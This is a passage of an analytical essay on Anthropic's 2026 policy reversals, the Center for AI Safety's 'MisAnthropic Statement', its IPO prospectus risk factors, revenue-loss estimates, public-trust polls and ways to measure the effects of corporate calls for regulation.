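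Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the others would lose the ability to do safety research. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate.

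Futurism suspected that the $200 million Pentagon contract had influenced the decision. Despite the suggestive timing, Anthropic was probably not trying to please the military, because two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost far more than the contract.

In February Anthropic gave up a promise, partly because no law existed. Its stated reason, that competition puts companies that show restraint at a disadvantage, is also its reason for wanting a law, so the change was consistent with its calls for regulation. But by October it was circulating a bill under which a court could rarely have forced it to stop. Someone who had accepted the February decision because a law would eventually take the promise's place had good reason to feel cheated by the bill.

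The policy also lost value as a signal. A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company, and Anthropic broke this one without visibly losing customers. Outsiders now have less reason to rely on its other voluntary commitments, including the embedded evaluators it promised in September.

Critics saw the loss differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and the faster race gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies present-day AI harms, thought Anthropic was merely shedding a "veneer of safety", since in her view it had always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes. Khlaaf had never believed in the policy, so Anthropic lost little credibility with her by dropping it.

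### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The same organisation had arranged the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed. The new statement accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also accused the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

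At least 80 people signed at first, and the organisers' newsletter *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the signatories ranged from Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI as fast as possible. Others included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

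The list's breadth makes it striking but harder to interpret, because an advocate of faster AI and an advocate of a pause can both call Anthropic hypocritical while wanting opposite laws. Some signatories also had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 partly support the charge about California. The charge about the race is the hardest to dismiss. In September, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and two months later Anthropic was selling shares partly on the basis of Claude's help in building its successors.

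Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, the company had said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Amodei had given a fuller defence in an earlier exchange with Calvin, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. Calvin had listed nine acts that seemed to contradict Anthropic's mission, including the draft bill, the dropped commitment and heavy spending on automated AI research. Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that had been commercially expensive. For example, Anthropic had held back its most capable models from February to June, and its biological safeguards blocked so many harmless requests that competitors used the problem as a selling point for their own models. He defended the policy changes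 as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that the company could have handled the bill better.

His examples are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about the draft, because a company willing to restrain itself may still resist giving anyone else the power to restrain it.

### Why criticism from allies costs more

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking self-serving regulation a year before the Center for AI Safety did. The center's accusation probably hurt the company's credibility more, and a simple calculation with invented figures can show why.

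Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a company sincerely wants regulation. An opponent of regulation would attack it with a probability of 90 percent if it were sincere and 95 percent if it were not. An ally would attack a sincere company with a probability of only 10 percent, but an insincere one with a probability of 50 percent. After an attack, the observer should think the company sincere with a probability of

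(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 59% if the attack comes from the opponent

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 23% if it comes from the ally.

The opponent's attack barely changes the observer's mind, because the opponent would have attacked anyway. The same is true of attacks from safety advocates who would condemn any company building frontier AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also attacked the draft, but he opposes building frontier AI at all, so his attack reveals little about Anthropic in particular. Calvin's attack is more informative, because in September his organisation and Anthropic had both backed a Massachusetts AI safety bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

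Allies also read long bills closely and tell sympathetic legislators whether to trust them, which a company can't do for itself. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers need the Baptists to make the moral case for a rule, and lose that case if the Baptists denounce them. Some allies also have influence inside the company. Mowshowitz said he hurried to publish partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions about the bill.

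This kind of criticism falls mainly on companies that ask for regulation in detail. OpenAI and Google had not circulated a comparable federal bill, so nobody could compare a draft with their promises. Bullock credited Anthropic with going further than other labs, but Calvin's anger received more attention.

There is still little evidence of lasting damage. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale the day after the statement. But the sale is poor evidence of Anthropic's credibility on safety, since investors may have expected it to keep its promises or may have been relieved that it had dropped an expensive one.

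Trust had also begun to weaken before the leak. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that, until Coxon left, Anthropic had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing researchers had given OpenAI. Anthropic has since faced a hostile reading of its bill and a petition from the organisation whose earlier statement Amodei signed. Still, Calvin found good provisions in the draft, and Mowshowitz welcomed Amodei's willingness to answer criticism in detail. Bullock expected stronger bills that provide for embedded auditors to reach Congress within months, and hoped Anthropic would support them.

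## The costs in Anthropic's prospectus, in polls and in revenue

Before it could sell shares, Anthropic had to tell investors what its policy positions might cost. It did so in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, ten days after its draft bill leaked. Its revenue figures allow a rough estimate of some of the cost. Polls and the share sale provide less direct evidence.

### What Anthropic told investors

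A prospectus lists the dangers a company faces, called risk factors. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the company left out an important one, but they can rarely complain about a warning that came to nothing, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which went public in June. Anthropic's risks range from losing key staff to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

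The political warnings are more specific than usual. Anthropic wrote that its policy advocacy and its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians. It said they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It did not name President Trump. The fullest list of possible consequences is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026):

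- investigations and enforcement that single the company out
- new regulatory or licensing requirements
- worse treatment in government contracts and security clearances
- immigration measures against its staff

Some of these are only possibilities. Anthropic described no case of an employee losing a visa, for example, and did not say how many staff were at risk. The February ban, the supply-chain designation and the June export controls, which it also described, had already happened. But Anthropic linked the ban to its refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to its support for any law. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, which is weak evidence of selective treatment because it covers the whole industry.

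Mint pointed out that companies with government customers routinely warn about their relations with officials, as SpaceX did. Anthropic went further and said the government's view of it could also affect its commercial customers and partners. Customers might delay a purchase, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

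Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and that it expected to continue. This is modest evidence of commitment, since saying so could have put off some buyers just before the share sale. But new shareholders can't force the company to stop its advocacy, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

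Anthropic's warnings about AI may cost it more than the politics. The company wrote that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It also faces a lawsuit from advocacy groups that accuse AI developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The plaintiffs in such a case could quote the prospectus, although Anthropic would have had to disclose the dangers even if it had never asked for a law.

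### Slowing down alone

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will allow embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless its competitors do. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to automate AI research. Anthropic therefore sees itself in something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

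The fear seems reasonable, because more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Many customers clearly switch to new models quickly, so if Anthropic released nothing for six months, some of them, though not all, would move to a competitor's. Anthropic acknowledged that its existing safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful companies.

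Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic said its call for a slower pace was about future models that could fully automate AI research. The article also reports that Anthropic told investors its safety work took a lot of resources and had an uncertain return, but that it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems.

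Amodei sounded firmer on the day the shares began trading, when he wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The two positions are compatible, because a company can hold back one unsafe model without slowing its research in general. They would conflict if making a model safe took a year and a competitor was ready in a month. Neither document covers what Anthropic would do then.

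### How much revenue was at stake

The loss of government business is the easiest to estimate. Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies provide less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 at $35 billion, and other published figures agree. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Moran gives $2.5 billion for the first nine months of that year and $33.2 billion for the same months of 2026. Revenue over the latest twelve months, in billions of dollars, was therefore

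(4.6 − 2.5) + 33.2 = 35.3.

One percent of that is about $350 million, so Anthropic's government contracts were worth less than $350 million a year, or less than $46 million if the company was using its 2025 revenue. The loss must be smaller still, because some agencies may be outside the federal government and a court suspended part of the restrictions in March.

The June suspension is harder to estimate, because Anthropic has not published its sales by model. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days:

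19 × $127 million ≈ $2.4 billion.

Sales were growing fast, so the daily figure in late June was probably above the average for the quarter. The third-quarter average, $184 million a day, gives a safer upper limit:

19 × $184 million ≈ $3.5 billion.

This assumes that Anthropic sold nothing during the suspension, but all its older models stayed on sale. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. If 30 percent of sales would have moved to the suspended models, and half of that money was lost rather than spent on older Claude models (both figures are invented), the loss would be about $0.5 billion, or 1.5 percent of a year's revenue.

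Neither estimate includes customers who left later because they no longer trusted Anthropic to keep its models available. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the suspension could have contributed. Ten percentage points of growth in the third quarter were worth about $1.2 billion, more than three times the upper limit for a year of government contracts. But Mowshowitz blamed the slower growth on disappointing Claude models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and perhaps the season. Growth of 145 percent in a quarter would also have been very hard to repeat.

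The estimates overstate what Anthropic's advocacy cost, because they measure the cost of government actions that mainly had other causes. The only large sum Anthropic certainly spent on influencing AI policy is the $20 million it gave to Public First Action, which was less than 0.1 percent of its revenue.

Anthropic's commercial customers matter much more than its government contracts. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, averaging about 12 percent each, and neither was tied to a long contract. If either left to avoid trouble with the White House, Anthropic would lose at least ten times as much as it could lose in government contracts. The warning about commercial customers therefore describes the most important political risk in the prospectus, although no customer of that size is known to have left for this reason.

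### Do people trust leaders who ask for regulation?

Two polls in 2026 asked Americans about individual AI leaders. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on 2–4 May and calculated each executive's net rating, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports the results. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine leaders to act responsibly on AI, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. TechSpot gives the full ranking, published in August.

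| Leader | Net rating among voters (May) | Trusted by people aged 18–34 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | −3 | 35% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | 24% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | 31% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | 29% |

Amodei did better than Altman and Zuckerberg in the first poll and worse than both in the second. The polls differ in who answered, what they were asked and when, so the reversal doesn't show that Amodei lost support over the summer. It may also have happened because he is less well known. In the CNBC poll, the shares who trusted and distrusted each leader add up to about 100 percent, so people apparently couldn't say they had never heard of someone, and many would probably say they didn't trust a leader they didn't know.

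Neither poll shows that calling for regulation makes a leader more trusted. Amodei and Altman have both called for it repeatedly, and most people distrust them. Nadella came first in both polls, though he has been much less prominent in these disputes. He may benefit from running a company whose products people have used for decades. In the co/efficient poll, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. The four popular companies have taken different positions on AI law, so their familiar products are a better explanation for their popularity than their policies.

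Most people also don't know enough to reward a company for its policy. Between 23 March and 3 April, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart, according to the firm's *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). People who can't tell Anthropic from OpenAI are unlikely to know which of them endorsed SB 53.

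The same survey suggests that a warning alone earns little trust. Interviewers quoted Elon Musk as saying that AI is a fundamental existential risk and asked whether people trusted him to manage it. Many took the warning seriously, but most did not trust him, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about. Opinions of Musk depend on much besides AI, so the result may not apply to Amodei.

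People in the survey reacted much better to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Supporters of both parties praised it, and some thought the blacklisting proved the company right. The survey question described both the refusal and the punishment, so many people may have first heard of them there. Still, the answers fit the theory of costly signals, since people could see that Anthropic had been punished for its position, and a company rarely suffers such an obvious penalty for calling for regulation.

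Other polls cover the AI industry as a whole. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Among those under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent. On 13 November YouGov asked people how trustworthy they rate the leaders of major AI companies in general (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)). These polls can track distrust of the industry, but they can't show whether people trust a leader who asks for regulation more than one who opposes it.

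Regulation itself is popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping its development to understand the risks better. Only 8 percent of the young people in the CNBC poll thought AI shouldn't be regulated. Support was lower in the co/efficient poll, where 58 percent of voters wanted more federal regulation. These differences are unsurprising. *What does the public think about AI* emphasises that results on this subject depend heavily on how pollsters phrase the question, whom they ask and when.

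People can agree with a company's policy and still distrust the company. They may even want rules because they distrust it, in which case Anthropic's support for the rules gives them no reason to trust it more. In the co/efficient poll, 83 percent of voters also distrusted Congress, the likely regulator, to regulate AI responsibly.

Amodei seems to accept that advocacy won't solve the public's negative view of AI. In August he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He doubted a publicity campaign would help but thought actually curing cancer might.

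### Customers, recruits and shareholders

Distrust does not stop people from using AI products. *Gen Z Now Treats Claude And OpenAI Like Consumer Brands* (Jarboe, 2026) cites YouGov data showing that the share of young adults who would consider using Claude doubled, as did the share for OpenAI. Yet only 28 percent of Americans trusted AI assistants. Because both companies gained, the increase probably had more to do with interest in AI than with either company's politics.

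After the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News. The praise in the Slingshot survey suggests that some people may have downloaded Claude to show support, but people who approve of a company don't necessarily buy its products. Anthropic was already growing fast before February, and Claude Code, its programming tool, was an important reason. Revenue would probably have risen steeply without the dispute, and might have risen even more.

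Some of the evidence comes from software developers, the group most likely to resent Anthropic's position on open-weight models. Vercel, a developer platform, routes its users' requests to the AI models they choose. Open models handled 13 percent of the text in April and more than half in August, during the dispute over open weights. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what developers spent there. The most obvious explanation is price, since developers can send large amounts of simple work to a cheap open model and pay for Claude when the work is hard. If they had been boycotting Anthropic, they would not have kept giving it most of their money.

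The effect on recruitment is even less clear. A company that asks for regulation may attract researchers who worry about AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. By the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and annual revenue of $6.6 million per employee. It can clearly hire, but a rising share price also attracts researchers, including those who don't care about AI law. The company's position could also drive away people who think it insincere, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned in September.

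The November share sale is the best evidence that Anthropic's politics didn't frighten investors. Anthropic had expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, even though technology shares were falling that week (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*).

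Several companies that had publicly disagreed with Anthropic in July over open-weight models also bought shares. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public one, and Microsoft and Amazon took part. All three sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they profit when it grows, whatever they think of its policies.

Investors could have applied a political discount to Anthropic's shares despite strong demand. The company had so many orders that it could have lost most of the investors who disliked its advocacy and still sold every share. Shareholders had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in August, but the price in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. TechCentral.ie attributes the decline to slower growth, although the appeals court's ruling and Amodei's call for a slowdown came in the same period. At that valuation, a 1 percent political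 discount would cost shareholders $15 billion, over four times the upper limit for lost sales in June. Nobody has measured any such discount, but it could be the largest cost of Anthropic's advocacy.

### What it would take to measure the effect

Measuring how a call for regulation affected a company requires comparing what happened to the company with what would have happened if it had kept quiet. An ideal experiment would choose at random which companies call for regulation, but there are only a handful of frontier companies, and researchers can't control what positions they take. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a poor substitute because both have asked for regulation, and they also differ in their products, customers and relations with the White House.

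Comparing Anthropic before and after an event is also hard, because the important events coincided with other news. The federal ban on Claude came at the same time as OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and Amodei's September essay came at the same time as news that OpenAI was delaying its share sale. The effect of Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 is easier to isolate, because the Pentagon dispute was not yet public and no government had taken a Claude model off the market. Daily counts of new customers, app downloads and job applications around that date would be more useful than quarterly revenue, because people who reacted to the endorsement would probably have done so within days.

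Public trust is easier to test. A pollster could describe an AI company to two randomly chosen groups, and tell only one of them that the company supports a law that would bind it. Any difference in trust beyond chance would then come from that sentence. Suppose 25 percent of people would trust the company without it and 30 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the pollster would need about

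7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250 people in each group.

(The 7.84 comes from those two requirements.) That is 2,500 people in all, more than twice as many as in the CNBC poll. Other groups could learn that the company had also lobbied to weaken the law, or that it had lost a contract for supporting it.

Philip Morris's poll of March 2001 was a crude version of this test, and the gain it predicted barely showed in the company's later reputation. Survey respondents have just read the relevant fact, while most customers never hear it or soon forget it. A company could measure real behaviour more closely by mentioning its policy in a random half of its advertisements or job postings and comparing the number of replies to each version.

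Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can also study how investors react to its advocacy. They would estimate how much the shares would have moved with the market on the day of an announcement, and attribute the rest of the change to the company's own news. Suppose Anthropic endorses a strict bill and its shares fall 4 percent on a day when the Nasdaq falls 2 percent. If its shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of the fall, and the endorsement might account for the remaining point. The method works only if the endorsement surprises investors and no other important company news comes out that day. Anthropic has made surprise less likely by telling investors in its prospectus that the advocacy will continue.
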